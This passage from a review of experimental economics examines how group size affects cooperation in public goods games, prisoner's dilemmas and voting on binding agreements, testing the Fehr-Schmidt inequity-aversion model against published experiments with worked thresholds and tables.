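About half of the participants never cooperated, which the model can easily explain, but 8 or 9 percent always did. In groups of thirty, where the model predicts no cooperation with either critical mass, 19 percent cooperated when the benefit levelled off at ten cooperators and 22 percent when it levelled off at twenty. They cooperated even though the top quarter of scorers entered a lottery for 50 euros, which gave people an extra reason to outscore others.

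The critical mass made no detectable difference (p = 0.82), although the model predicts a large effect in groups of fifteen and twenty. With a critical mass of twenty, up to 40 percent of people in the 1999 calibration would cooperate if they expected everyone else to, and with a critical mass of ten nobody would. The comparison was between only 56 people and 51, and pessimistic expectations could shrink the predicted gap. But the people who cooperated in groups of thirty gave up money even though no combination of envy, guilt and expectations that the model allows would lead them to do so.

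Corrections to the two papers do not affect these findings. The *Correction* (2015) to the earlier paper fixes a link to the data, and the *Author Correction* (2019) by Pereda and colleagues adds a missing co-author to a reference.

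## Repeated experiments with groups of different sizes

Most evidence on group size comes from repeated games, in which people play for ten or more rounds and see the results of each round before the next. These experiments cover more group sizes than the one-shot games, with groups of up to 100 players. But they test the Fehr-Schmidt model less directly, because repetition gives people reasons to contribute that are unrelated to envy or guilt.

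### What repetition adds

Players learn how the game works and what to expect of each other. In the model, learning about each other moves a group from the case where nobody knows who the free riders are towards the case where everybody knows, so group size can start to matter even at a fixed γ.

Repetition also lets players influence each other. A selfish player may contribute early on to keep conditional cooperators contributing later. How well this works depends on both γ and group size. If k players contribute one unit each, each of them gets back kγ, so they gain from contributing together only if kγ is above 1. This takes two contributors at γ = 0.75 and four at γ = 0.3. Four players are everybody in a group of four but only a tenth of a group of forty. A selfish player who thinks ahead therefore has a better chance of finding enough partners in the larger group, although the Fehr-Schmidt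 threshold at γ = 0.3 is 0.7 in both.

Kim and Walker (1984) made an argument for the opposite effect. They suggested that people in small groups are more aware that their own free riding may discourage others from cooperating.

The first and last rounds come closest to a one-shot game, but neither is equivalent to one. In the first round, players know nothing about each other, but their choices can affect how others play later. In the last round, there is no later play to influence, but players remember how the others behaved.

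### Public goods games with a fixed return

Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in small groups*, collected earlier experiments that varied group size while holding γ constant, and retested the results using the original data. Five of these experiments repeated the game. Isaac, Walker and Thomas (1984) and Isaac and Walker (1988) compared groups of four and ten, and Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) added groups of 40 and 100. Carpenter (2007), studying how people punish free riders, compared groups of five and ten and formed new groups at random every round. Weimann and colleagues (2012) compared groups of 60 and 100 at very low returns. The table gives average contributions over all rounds as a percentage of the endowment, with Nosenzo and colleagues' own experiment at the bottom.

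| Experiment | Players | Lower return | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac, Walker and Thomas, new players | 4, 10 | γ = 0.3: 27%, 33% | γ = 0.75: 65%, 65% |
| Isaac, Walker and Thomas, experienced players | 4, 10 | γ = 0.3: 12%, 34% | γ = 0.75: 50%, 54% |
| Isaac and Walker | 4, 10 | γ = 0.3: 13%, 29% | γ = 0.75: 50%, 46% |
| Isaac, Walker and Williams | 4, 10, 40, 100 | γ = 0.3: 18%, 26%, 44%, 40% | γ = 0.75: 43%, 44%, 39%, 38% |
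| Carpenter | 5, 10 | γ = 0.375: 37%, 54% | γ = 0.75: 50%, 70% |
| Weimann and colleagues | 60, 100 | γ = 0.02: 11%, 13% | γ = 0.04: 20%, 23% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 4, 8 | γ = 0.3: 11%, 23% | γ = 0.75: 65%, 49% |

If people expect the same share of free riders in every group size, the model predicts no difference within any cell of the table. The three studies by Isaac and his colleagues found roughly that at γ = 0.75. At γ = 0.3 the prediction is wrong in every study, because larger groups contributed more, at least up to 40 players.

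Some of these differences rest on few independent observations, because people who play together influence each other. Carpenter's 210 participants made 2,100 choices but provide only 13 independent observations. The large differences he found are not significant when Nosenzo and colleagues test them using only the independent observations, although they are significant at the 1 percent level in a regression like his own. The more reliable results at low returns are the rise from 13 to 29 percent in Isaac and Walker's study and the jump between groups of ten and forty in Isaac, Walker and Williams's.

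A larger group could also earn more money at fixed γ, which is one possible explanation for Barcelo and Capraro's one-shot result but can't be the whole explanation here. According to Shank and colleagues, Isaac and Walker adjusted the endowments so that full cooperation paid each person the same amount in groups of four and ten, and contributions at γ = 0.3 still more than doubled.

Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis pooled 27 public goods experiments and found a positive effect of group size on contributions, significant only at the 10 percent level. One would expect a weak average effect from combining experiments with low returns, where size seems to raise contributions, and experiments with high returns, where it mostly doesn't, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in either case.

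The largest of these experiments was run online. In *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016) recruited 1,110 people from the general population, instead of the usual students, and placed them in groups of 10, 40 and 100. Initial contributions were similar in all three sizes but declined more slowly in the larger groups, so a tenfold increase in size raised efficiency by 10 percent.

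In this experiment, the share of people who gave nothing did not change with group size, which is consistent with people free riding because their β is below a fixed threshold. Participants nevertheless persistently believed that larger groups contained more free riders. In the model, that belief should have made conditional cooperators contribute less in large groups, but those who contributed gave more.

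### Similar starts, different declines

The experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues shows most clearly how a size effect can develop over time. In it, 364 Nottingham students played ten rounds in fixed groups, with 20 tokens per round. After each round, players saw what every member of their group had done and earned. At γ = 0.75, groups had two, three, four or eight members.

| Players | First round | Average of ten rounds | Last round |
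|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 71% | 55% | 25% |
| 4 | 74% | 65% | 31% |
| 8 | 77% | 49% | 19% |

First-round contributions hardly differed between group sizes. From the second round to the ninth, they stayed fairly stable in pairs and fell in the larger groups, fastest in groups of eight. In a regression, each additional member sped up the decline by about one percentage point of the endowment per round. Average contributions differed significantly between pairs and groups of eight (p = 0.004), but they didn't fall with every increase in group size, as groups of three contributed less than groups of four.

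This looks like the model's two predictions applying in turn. At the start, players don't know who the free riders are, and group size makes no difference. Once they have watched each other, cooperation begins to break down in groups with a free rider, and larger groups are more likely to have one. Under the 1999 calibration, 30 percent of people are selfish, so the chance of a group with no selfish member is 49 percent for pairs, 34 percent for groups of three, 24 percent for groups of four and 6 percent for groups of eight.

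The last round does not fit this account so well. If pairs kept contributing because both partners would have felt guilty about free riding, they would have had no reason to stop in round ten. But contributions dropped from a high, stable level to 27 percent, and the differences between group sizes were no longer significant. Many people in the successful pairs must have been contributing for the sake of later rounds. The faster decline in larger groups may therefore mainly show that this kind of cooperation is harder to keep up among eight people than between two. However, with only 10 to 20 groups of each size, a moderate difference in the last round could easily have gone undetected.

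### Low returns

At γ = 0.3, the same experiment produced the opposite size effect. Groups of four contributed 40 percent in the first round, and groups of eight contributed 52 percent (p = 0.042). Contributions then fell at about the same pace in both, to 0.3 and 2.7 percent in the last round.

Nobody in the 1999 calibration has a β of 0.7 or more, so the model predicts zero contributions at this return for any group size. Actual contributions are almost zero in the last round but far above zero in the first.

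Raising the highest β from 0.6 to 0.8, which the ultimatum data also allow, would not help much. A player with β = 0.8 at γ = 0.3 tolerates free riding by at most 6.25 percent of the others, and less if her envy is stronger than her guilt. In a group of eight, she would stop contributing as soon as she noticed one free rider. She could contribute at first if she was very optimistic, but the model would still need an explanation for why people are more optimistic in groups of eight.

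Weimann and colleagues' results are even harder to reconcile with the Fehr-Schmidt model. At γ = 0.02, a contributor needs a β of at least 0.98. She also contributes only if less than 1 percent of the others free ride. In a group of 60 or 100, one person is more than 1 percent of the others, so the model allows contributions only if every member contributes. That is hard to believe of groups that gave 11 and 13 percent on average. Doubling the return to 0.04 nearly doubled contributions, although it lowers the threshold for β only to 0.96, which is still far above most people's measured β.

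Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that larger groups contribute more at low returns because people care about the total benefit they create, which grows with the number of beneficiaries. They think this effect is most visible where cooperation is low to begin with, because groups that already contribute a lot have little room to contribute more. That is plausible for their own experiment, where first-round contributions at γ = 0.75 were around 75 percent. It fits the results of Isaac, Walker and Williams less well, because their groups of four gave only 43 percent at the same return and their larger groups gave no more.

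Another explanation is the number of contributors needed for a joint gain. At γ = 0.3, if one member of a group of four free rides, the other three each get back 0.9 units for every unit they contribute, so they would do better to stop. In a group of eight, four contributors each get back 1.2 units per unit, even if the other four contribute nothing. At γ = 0.75, any two contributors gain, so a few free riders are much less of a threat in a group of either size.

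Carpenter's experiment suggests that this explanation is incomplete. He formed new groups every round, so people could expect little repayment from those they had helped, yet contributions at γ = 0.375 were 37 percent in groups of five and 54 percent in groups of ten. However, regrouping does not always remove the incentive to think ahead. Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group Size and Cooperation among Strangers*, derive conditions under which a whole population can sustain cooperation even when groups are drawn at random each round. Defection spreads once it starts, which gives everyone a reason not to start it. Their game has no fixed end, though, while Carpenter's lasted ten rounds.

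Confusion is also unlikely to explain why larger groups contributed more. If it were the only reason, practice should have narrowed the gap between small and large groups. In Isaac, Walker and Thomas's experiments, experienced players in groups of four at γ = 0.3 gave 12 percent, compared with 27 percent for new players, but in groups of ten experienced and new players gave about the same. These comparisons involve too few groups for a meaningful significance test, so they are only suggestive.

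### The "bad apple" account

In 1972, Marwell and Schmitt proposed the "bad apple" hypothesis that many people cooperate only as long as everyone else does, so one person who refuses is enough to make cooperation break down. If a fixed proportion of the population refuses, larger groups are more likely to contain such a person.

Taken literally, this predicts large differences between group sizes. Suppose 5 percent of people are bad apples. A random group of four has an 81 percent chance of containing none, but a group of 100 has a less than 1 percent chance, so cooperation should collapse in almost every group of 100. But at γ = 0.75, groups of 100 in Isaac, Walker and Williams's experiment contributed 38 percent on average, compared with 43 percent in groups of four.

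This effect is milder in the Fehr-Schmidt model, because players react to the share of free riders, and a single free rider barely changes that share in a large group. This can explain why cooperation doesn't collapse in every large group, but only if free riders are rarer than in the 1999 calibration.

Nosenzo and colleagues found that cooperation declined faster in larger groups when they compared groups of two to eight at a high return, but not when they compared groups of four and eight at a low return. Diederich and colleagues found that it declined more slowly in larger groups when they compared groups of 10 to 100. A single free rider may well ruin cooperation in a small group whose other members are cooperating, but the evidence does not support extending this to large groups.

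### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

In the N-person prisoner's dilemma with b and c fixed, the Fehr-Schmidt model predicts that cooperation falls or stays the same as group size increases. Results from repeated experiments are broadly consistent with this prediction. Marwell and Schmitt compared groups of two and three, and Bonacich and colleagues (1976) compared groups of three, six and nine. In both studies, cooperating cost the player the same amount and raised the group's total by the same amount at every group size, and there was less cooperation in larger groups.

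Bonacich and colleagues also ran a version in which the total benefit grew with the group, as it does in a public goods game with fixed γ, and larger groups cooperated more. The effect of group size therefore depended on what they held fixed. The model predicts the decrease in cooperation they found in the other version, but not this increase.

In an experiment by Grujić and colleagues (2012), groups of two cooperated more than groups of three, but groups of three cooperated about as much as groups of four or five. Barcelo and Capraro describe the experiment as holding b and c constant, whereas Nosenzo and colleagues list it among studies that changed the private or social incentives along with group size. The two descriptions contradict each other, because holding b and c constant would also hold these incentives constant. The result is therefore weak support for a prediction that applies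 only if b and c are fixed.

The most detailed evidence comes from Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*. Their participants played 21 games each, in groups of two, three, four, six or nine that changed from game to game. During a game they could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and see what share of the group was cooperating. Each game had an expected length of one minute but could stop at any time, so there was no last round in which to defect safely.

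In the basic version, which they call "neutral", everyone earns points at a rate of 14 if all cooperate and 10 if all defect. A lone defector earns 18 and a lone cooperator 6. Payoffs in between depend on the share of the others who cooperate. This is exactly the N-person prisoner's dilemma with b = 8 and c = 4, plus a fixed 10 points for everyone. The Fehr-Schmidt threshold is therefore

4 / [4 + 8/(N − 1)] = (N − 1)/(N + 1)

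Two other versions change one payoff each. In the "defensive" version a lone cooperator earns only 2, and in the "offensive" version a lone defector earns 22. The same calculation gives these thresholds for a player who expects everyone else to cooperate:

| Players | Neutral | Defensive | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
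| 6 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Across the three versions, cooperation fell with every increase in group size, from 57.2 percent in pairs to 13.2 percent in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more as they played more games. Groups of four or more did not, and they usually lost almost all their cooperation within the first minute.

The model correctly predicts that cooperation falls as groups get larger, but selfish players could produce the same decline. Suppose a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for good. With payoffs like these and a game likely to continue, that strategy can sustain cooperation among selfish players in a group of any size. Martínez-Martínez and Normann designed the payoffs so that the condition for this is the same at every size. But cooperating is riskier in a larger group. If each of the other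 players either follows that strategy or always defects, one defector is enough to end cooperation. Their formula for the neutral game implies that a selfish player in a pair should cooperate if she thinks there is at least a 0.2 percent chance that her partner will. In a group of four she needs a 12 percent chance for each of the others, and in a group of nine 45 percent. They attribute the decline to this strategic uncertainty and don't need guilt to explain it.

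The defensive version helps distinguish the two explanations. The Fehr-Schmidt threshold is lower there than in the neutral version at every group size, because a defector who exploits cooperators ends up further ahead of them and should feel more guilt. But cooperating is also riskier, because an exploited cooperator loses more. Cooperation was about 9 percentage points lower in the defensive version, as the risk explanation predicts. Doubts about the partner don't obviously allow the model to explain this difference. In a one-shot game between two people, a player with α = 1 and β = 0.6 would need an 81 percent chance of a cooperative partner to cooperate in the defensive version and 83 percent in the neutral one.

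Boczoń and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment with groups of two, four and ten, using a game in which a player benefits from the others' cooperation only if all of them cooperate. A lone defector therefore hurts every other player as much in a group of ten as in a pair, which keeps the Fehr-Schmidt threshold constant across group sizes when everyone else cooperates. According to Martínez-Martínez and Normann, Boczoń and colleagues still found similar effects of strategic uncertainty, and showed that players could overcome it by communicating. An inequity-averse player may also find it harder to trust nine people than one, but the size effect would then come from her beliefs and not from a change in her threshold.

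Martínez-Martínez and Normann also let some participants choose any level of cooperation between zero and full. Cooperation was significantly lower than with the all-or-nothing choice. Group size also had a weaker effect. Each additional player lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point instead of about 5, perhaps because cooperation was already lower and had less room to fall. So the action set matters as well as N, which makes it risky to compare a yes-or-no prisoner's dilemma with a public goods game that allows contributions of any size.

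### Fixed return against fixed multiplier

Shank and colleagues avoided that problem by testing both ways of enlarging a group, with γ held constant and with the multiplier held constant, in one public goods game. They recruited 390 people online, who played 31 rounds in 99 groups. In each round a player either kept or contributed 100 points and then saw how many members had contributed, but not which ones. The study compared pairs at γ = 0.6 and γ = 0.8 with groups of five that had either the same γ or the same multiplier.

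| Players | What stays fixed | γ | Threshold for β | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | starting point | 0.6 | 0.4 | 35% |
| 5 | return | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | multiplier 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 16% |
| 2 | starting point | 0.8 | 0.2 | 63% |
| 5 | return | 0.8 | 0.2 | 61% |
| 5 | multiplier 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 24% |

With the multiplier fixed, cooperation fell in both cases, as the rising thresholds imply, although the drop from 35 to 16 percent is only marginally significant (p = 0.066). With γ fixed at 0.8, cooperation did not change, which the model also predicts. With γ fixed at 0.6, it rose by 25 percentage points (p = 0.037), which the model doesn't predict unless people expected more cooperation in groups of five. In two places the paper states that cooperation was higher in the fixed-multiplier groups than in the fixed-return groups, but the reported averages clearly show the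 opposite.

The decline with a fixed multiplier is much larger than in one-shot games, where Gächter and Marino Fages found only a small drop even between groups of three and thirty. Repetition may magnify a small initial difference, because groups with a low return seem unable to recover from a bad round.

Shank and colleagues looked at groups of five after the first round in which at most one person contributed. In the next round, the groups averaged 0.71 and 0.75 contributors at the two lowest returns, 1.67 at γ = 0.6, and 2.33 at γ = 0.8. Two contributors are enough to gain by acting together at these higher returns, whereas at γ = 0.24 it takes all five.

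Under the one-shot Fehr-Schmidt model, a player who expects the next round to be as bad should give nothing at any of these returns, because at least three of the four others would be free riding. The people who contributed again at the higher returns were probably trying to get the others to start contributing, and would lose 20 or 40 points if nobody followed.

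## Whether people weigh large groups as the model assumes

All the group-size predictions so far depend on the division by N − 1 in the Fehr-Schmidt utility function, which makes a player react to the average gap between her payoff and the others' payoffs. People might instead add the gaps up, or care less about others when there are many of them, and either would change the predictions.

### Averaging, adding and losing interest

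We can compare these cases by multiplying both inequity terms by a factor w that equals 1 in a pair. A player who averages has w = 1 in every group, and a player who adds has w = N − 1. For a player who loses interest, w shrinks as the group grows, and the table uses w = 1/√(N − 1). When everyone else cooperates, a player's threshold for β is the model's usual threshold divided by w.

| Game | Players | Averages | Adds | Loses interest |
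|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game, γ = 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Public goods game, γ = 0.5 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.01 | above 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, b = 30, c = 10 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, b = 30, c = 10 | 11 | 0.77 | 0.08 | above 1 |

If people add up their payoff differences with the other players rather than averaging them, group size has a positive effect on cooperation in the public goods game, as already noted. The predicted effect in the prisoner's dilemma also changes from negative to positive. A defector in a group of eleven who earns 13 cents more than each of the ten others is ahead by a total of 130 cents, compared with 40 in a pair. If people instead care less about inequality as the group grows, the effect is negative in both games.

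If players add up their envy and guilt over everyone else in the group instead of averaging them, they still need to trust others to contribute, because envy grows with group size as guilt does. In a large group, the money cost of contributing is trivial compared with these feelings, so the return γ hardly matters. A player contributes if βp is larger than α(1 − p), where α is the weight she puts on envy, β is the weight she puts on guilt, and p is the share of the others she expects to contribute. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, she has to expect more than 62.5 percent of them to contribute.

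If people add up their payoff differences with others instead of averaging them, some of the model's worst failures would disappear. In Gächter and Marino Fages's groups of thirty, most people were conditional cooperators even though the usual threshold was 0.96. The threshold for people who add would be 0.03.

But adding implies, strangely, that some people would gladly throw away their own money. If a person with β = 0.425 is ahead of three others, each dollar she destroys narrows three gaps by a dollar and relieves guilt worth 1.275 dollars. Restricting β to below 1 rules this out for people who average, but for people who add, the limit would have to be 1/(N − 1).

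A weighting between the two would fit both of Barcelo and Capraro's one-shot results. If w grows with the number of others to the power 0.3, the public goods threshold falls from 0.36 in groups of four to 0.17 in groups of forty, while the prisoner's dilemma threshold still rises, from 0.25 in pairs to 0.39 in groups of eleven. But this exponent was picked after seeing the data. Wu and colleagues found the same contributions in groups of 4 and 40 at a fixed return, which is no reason to move away from w = 1.

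### Costs spread over many people

Contributions also depend on beliefs about the other players, so a cleaner test lets one person decide for everybody. *Us and Them* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2014) reports such a test with 383 students in Munich. A decider chose how many units of a good to provide, from zero to ten. Each unit benefited a poor receiver and cost each "payer" one token. Groups had 1, 3, 6 or 40 payers, so the total cost of a unit rose with the number of payers.

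In one version, the decider also earned a token per unit. The average number of units provided was about a quarter lower with three payers than with one, and then leveled off, at 5.83 with six payers and 5.68 with forty. With forty payers, the average choice earned the decider and the receiver 5.69 tokens each and reduced the group's total by 216.

The Fehr-Schmidt model predicts something close to this result, even though it looks like indifference to large groups. The decider and the payers start with 15 tokens each and the receiver with 5. Each unit puts the decider two tokens further ahead of each payer and hardly changes her lead over the receiver. With n payers and a receiver who earns 0.8 tokens per unit, her average lead therefore grows by (2n + 0.2)/(n + 1) tokens per unit, which is 1.1 with one payer, 1.55 with three, and never more than 2. The model predicts that she provides all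 ten units if her β is below the threshold in the table and none if it is above. The last column shows how many units were provided on average by people whose earlier choices as dictators came closest to helping whoever had least.

| Payers | Threshold if she averages | Threshold if she adds | Units provided by people who helped the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 4.4 |
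| 6 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 4.7 |

With forty payers, the receiver earned a full token per unit, which barely affects the threshold. Averaging predicts the observed pattern, an early drop followed by a plateau. If people added up the inequality instead of averaging it, anyone with even slight guilt would refuse to provide the good when forty others had to pay for it. But people who had shared their own money in a dictator game still provided nearly half the maximum.

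The other version fits the model much less well. Here the decider earned nothing, the receiver gained one token per unit and each payer lost one. With six payers, each unit narrows one gap by a token and widens six others by a token, so a decider with any guilt at all should provide nothing. This holds whether she averages or adds the gaps, because she has no money of her own at stake. Deciders provided 3.32 units on average with six payers and 3.40 with forty. A purely selfish decider is indifferent and may choose any amount, but the people who had helped the poorest provided more than four units in both cases.

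The Fehr-Schmidt formula gives each payer the same weight as the receiver, so forty payers together count forty times as much. Many participants seem to have weighed the payers as a single party against the receiver. Schumacher and colleagues model this with a utility function in which the weight on the payers as a group rises with their number at first and then levels off.

Their dictator games support the same conclusion. The decider could pay to help the receiver, while the payers were onlookers with a fixed 15 tokens each. In the model, nobody would give anything, because a giver falls behind every onlooker and the receiver is only one of the people she compares herself with. But participants gave about a fifth of the maximum, regardless of the number of onlookers, so they apparently didn't compare themselves with the onlookers.

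Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2016) later repeated the experiment with 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 payers in *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off*. Provision again dropped once as the number of payers grew, then stayed flat. With 32 payers, people in one game provided 5.6 units on average, which created benefits of 11.2 and total costs of 179.2. They estimated that about 65 percent of people cared about others but ignored the size of the affected group, either when only the decider gained or when only the receiver did.

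An earlier study by James Andreoni (2007) found more sensitivity to group size. He estimated that giving a dollar to one person was worth as much to the giver as giving 21 cents to each of ten people. The figure would be 10 cents if people added up the benefits, and a dollar if they cared only about the average recipient. Schumacher and colleagues suspect that the experiments' designs explain the difference. Andreoni's participants made choices for several group sizes and may have wanted to look consistent, whereas each participant in the Schumacher study saw only one size. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that people can take group size into account when an experiment draws attention to it.

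### Giving alone and voting together

The dictator games with onlookers raised the question of who belongs to the comparison group. *Preferences for Giving Versus Preferences for Redistribution* (Mollerstrom, Strulov-Shlain and Taubinsky, 2021) reports an online experiment that bears directly on this question, with groups of 4 or 200 players. Half the players in each group were rich, with 350 cents, and half were poor, with 10 cents. Everyone decided what they would do if they were rich. They could pay 80, 100 or 120 cents to create a gift of 100 cents, which was either split equally among all the poor players or given to a single one. They could also vote on whether every rich player should pay that price so that every poor player would get 100 cents.

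The table shows the results for the 1,307 people who passed the comprehension questions and responded consistently to the price. The thresholds are for a price of 100 cents and assume that a rich player averages her leads over the poor players only or, if she has a partner, compares herself only with that partner.

| Choice | Threshold, 4 players | Threshold, 200 players | Agreed, 4 players | Agreed, 200 players |
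|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift split among all the poor | 0.67 | 0.99 | 33% | 15% |
| Gift to "a random one" of the poor | 0.67 | 0.99 | 43% | 34% |
| Gift to "your paired" poor player | 0.5 | 0.5 | 51% | 49% |
| Vote for all the rich to give | 0.5 | 0.5 | 51% | 49% |

Averaging explains why individual giving falls with group size while support for redistribution doesn't. A gift of one dollar raises the average payoff of the poor players by 50 cents in the small group and by one cent in the large one. A successful vote raises it by a dollar in both. If people added up their leads over poorer players instead of averaging them, the threshold for voting yes would fall from 0.25 in a group of four to 0.005 in a group of 200. Support would be much higher in the large group, unless nearly everyone who voted no felt no guilt at all.

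The levels of agreement also fit surprisingly well. About half the participants agreed where the threshold for β is 0.5. That proportion lies between the shares of people with a β of at least 0.5 in the 1999 calibration and in Blanco and colleagues' sample.

But this works only because the table leaves the other rich players out. The Fehr-Schmidt formula includes them, and the threshold for voting yes is then 0.75 in the small group, where two of the three others are poor, and 0.995 in the large one, where 100 of the 199 others are. Nobody in the 1999 calibration would vote for redistribution in either. Mollerstrom and colleagues conclude that the model predicts more support in large groups, but this is a slip. The prediction depends on the factor N/(N − 1), which falls as N rises. (Their printed condition also doubles the guilt term, by leaving out that only half the players are poor.)

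The second and third rows are hard to explain with any fixed comparison group. In the group of 200, a gift to "a random one" of the poor and a gift to "your paired" player have the same effect on everyone's money, yet 34 percent of people made the first gift and 49 percent made the second. The wording seems to have changed whom they compared themselves with. In a public goods experiment, then, the N in the formula may not be the number of people in the group. A participant who thinks of "the others" as one typical person treats the game as if it had two players, so adding more players won't change her decision.

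Participants also decided whether, if they were poor, they would vote to take 100 cents from every rich player, at no cost or benefit to themselves. Anyone with an α above zero should vote yes, but only 11.5 percent did. This is evidence against envy as a general dislike of being behind. However, these rich players had become rich by chance. People may well feel much more resentment toward someone who gets ahead by free riding, in which case α measures a reaction to conduct as well as to money.

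### Taking from sixteen people

*Generous with individuals and selfish to the masses* (Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ritschel, 2022) reports a starker contrast. In its "Big Robber" game, 320 of the 640 participants could each take up to half the earnings of sixteen other people, or about 100 euros. More than half of them took the maximum, over 80 percent took at least a third of the earnings, and almost nobody took nothing. Yet the same people shared money in an ordinary dictator game over 10 euros.

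A person who averages inequality across everyone affected can treat a large group more selfishly than a single person, even if her social preferences stay the same. Suppose everyone has 10 units and she can take 5 from each of sixteen people. She would gain 80 and end up 85 ahead of each victim, so she takes the units if 80 > 85β, or β < 0.94. In a dictator game with one recipient, she keeps everything only if β < 0.5. Someone with β = 0.6 would therefore share equally in the dictator game but take from the sixteen.

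Someone who added up the gaps would rob the group only if her β were below 0.06. Almost no one declined to rob, which is strong evidence that people don't add up the gaps. *Selfish to the Masses* also explains its own results by comparing a person with the average of the others, but it measures the gap in shares of total income.

The experiment doesn't show that averaging is the whole explanation, because it changed the stakes along with the number of people. A hundred euros may tempt people who would happily give away five. The size of the stakes makes no difference in the linear Fehr-Schmidt model, but it could easily matter in reality.

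### Agreements that need everyone's consent

The experiments described so far measure how one person treats a group. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, show how the same preferences can affect behavior when people have to agree. Their 308 participants played twenty rounds in fixed groups of 4, 8 or 12. At the start of each round, players said whether they were willing to bind themselves to contribute. Those who were willing learned how many had joined and then voted on the agreement. If all of them accepted, each had to contribute all 10 points and pay a fee of 1 point. If any of them voted no, the agreement failed and all players could contribute what they liked. Players who had not joined could always contribute what they liked, and they shared in the benefits.

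The multiplier was 2.4 in every group, so γ was 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and payoffs were the same whenever the same share of the group joined. When s of the N players join, a member earns 24s/N − 1 and an outsider who contributes nothing earns 10 + 24s/N, which is always 11 points more.

Now take a member who expects no contributions from outsiders, and none from anybody if the agreement fails. She would then earn 10 points and be level with everyone. She accepts the agreement if

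24s/N − 1 − α · 11(N − s)/(N − 1) ≥ 10

The last term on the left is her envy, a gap of 11 points to each of N − s outsiders averaged over N − 1 others. Solving for α gives the largest value at which she accepts:

**α ≤ (N − 1)(24s/N − 11) / [11(N − s)]**

| Players | One outsider | A quarter of the group outside | A quarter outside, if she adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 0.32 |
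| 12 | 11 | 2.3 | 0.21 |

A single outsider becomes much easier for a member to accept as the group grows. He makes up a smaller share of the people she compares herself with, and she earns more, 21 points when eleven of twelve have joined compared with 17 when three of four have. When a quarter of the group stays outside, she always earns 17 points and the limit barely changes with group size. A person who adds up the payoff gaps instead of averaging them would find the same quarter harder to accept in a larger group, because it contains more people.

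Detemple and Kosfeld counted the people who voted against every agreement that covered at least three quarters of the group but not all of it. They were 19 percent of the voters in groups of four, 24 percent in groups of eight and 16 percent in groups of twelve, and the differences were not significant. Averaging predicts this result when the share of outsiders is constant, and the result is again evidence against adding.

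The model predicts votes less accurately when an agreement leaves out a single player. Under the 1999 calibration, the 10 percent of people with α = 4 should reject an agreement among three out of four players but accept one among seven out of eight or eleven out of twelve. The shares of votes in favor were 76, 70 and 90 percent, respectively. These differences are not significant, and the share does not rise steadily with group size. In the model, a person would reject an agreement among eleven out of twelve only with an α above 11. That is an extraordinary amount of envy, although ultimatum games can't rule it out.

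Some of these votes require less envy than the table suggests. Players still contributed something after an agreement failed, 3.7 points on average in groups of four, so a player lost less by vetoing one. Using actual contributions, Detemple and Kosfeld calculate that an α of 1.24, 1.94 or 1.70 is enough for a player to reject an agreement that leaves out a quarter of the group. Around 30 percent of Blanco and colleagues' participants had an α of at least 1.25, so the number of objectors is not unusually high.

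Strategy is another possible motive. A member of a full agreement earns 23 points, so a patient selfish player might reject 17 points now, hoping the outsider will join later. The objectors accepted full agreements at least 96 percent of the time, which fits both envy and strategy.

Whatever their motive, the objectors were about equally common in all three group sizes, but larger groups reached agreement much less often. Groups of four formed an agreement in 39 percent of rounds, groups of eight in 15 percent and groups of twelve in 11 percent. Average contributions were 6.0, 3.2 and 2.4 points respectively.

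The unanimity rule accounts for much of this. If a fifth of people object to any outsider, an agreement with s members passes with probability 0.8 to the power s, since none of the members can be an objector. The table shows this probability for agreements with one outsider, along with the chance that a simple majority of members would accept. The last column gives the actual pass rate for agreements that covered at least three quarters of the group but not all of it.

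| Players | Members | All accept | A majority accepts | Passed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 51% | 90% | 44% |
| 8 | 7 | 21% | 97% | 11% |
| 12 | 11 | 9% | 99% | 13% |

Each added member is another person who might object, so the share of groups with at least one objector rose from 42 percent to 77 and then 90 percent as groups grew. With the same preferences, a majority rule would make agreement more likely in larger groups, because a larger group is less likely to contain a majority of objectors by chance.

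Groups could have avoided the problem if everyone had joined, since even the objectors accepted full agreements. All players joined in 37 percent of the proposed agreements in groups of four, but in only 12 percent in groups of eight and 2 percent in groups of twelve. Most of this drop also arises because a full agreement needs more players to join in a larger group. If each player joined 78 percent of the time, independently of the others, the figures would be 37, 14 and 5 percent.

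Some outsiders also changed their behavior after a vote rejected a nearly complete agreement. In groups of four, 45 percent of them joined in the next round, compared with 28 percent in the larger groups. In the model, outsiders always prefer to stay out if they expect the others to go ahead without them, so they join only if staying out would make the agreement fail. The larger groups usually had several outsiders, and when there are several, one of them joining is often not enough to satisfy the objectors.

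A majority rule would not easily solve the problem. Detemple and Kosfeld point out that someone must have the authority to enforce the rules, and many groups have trouble cooperating precisely because nobody has that authority.

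## Other models applied to the same results

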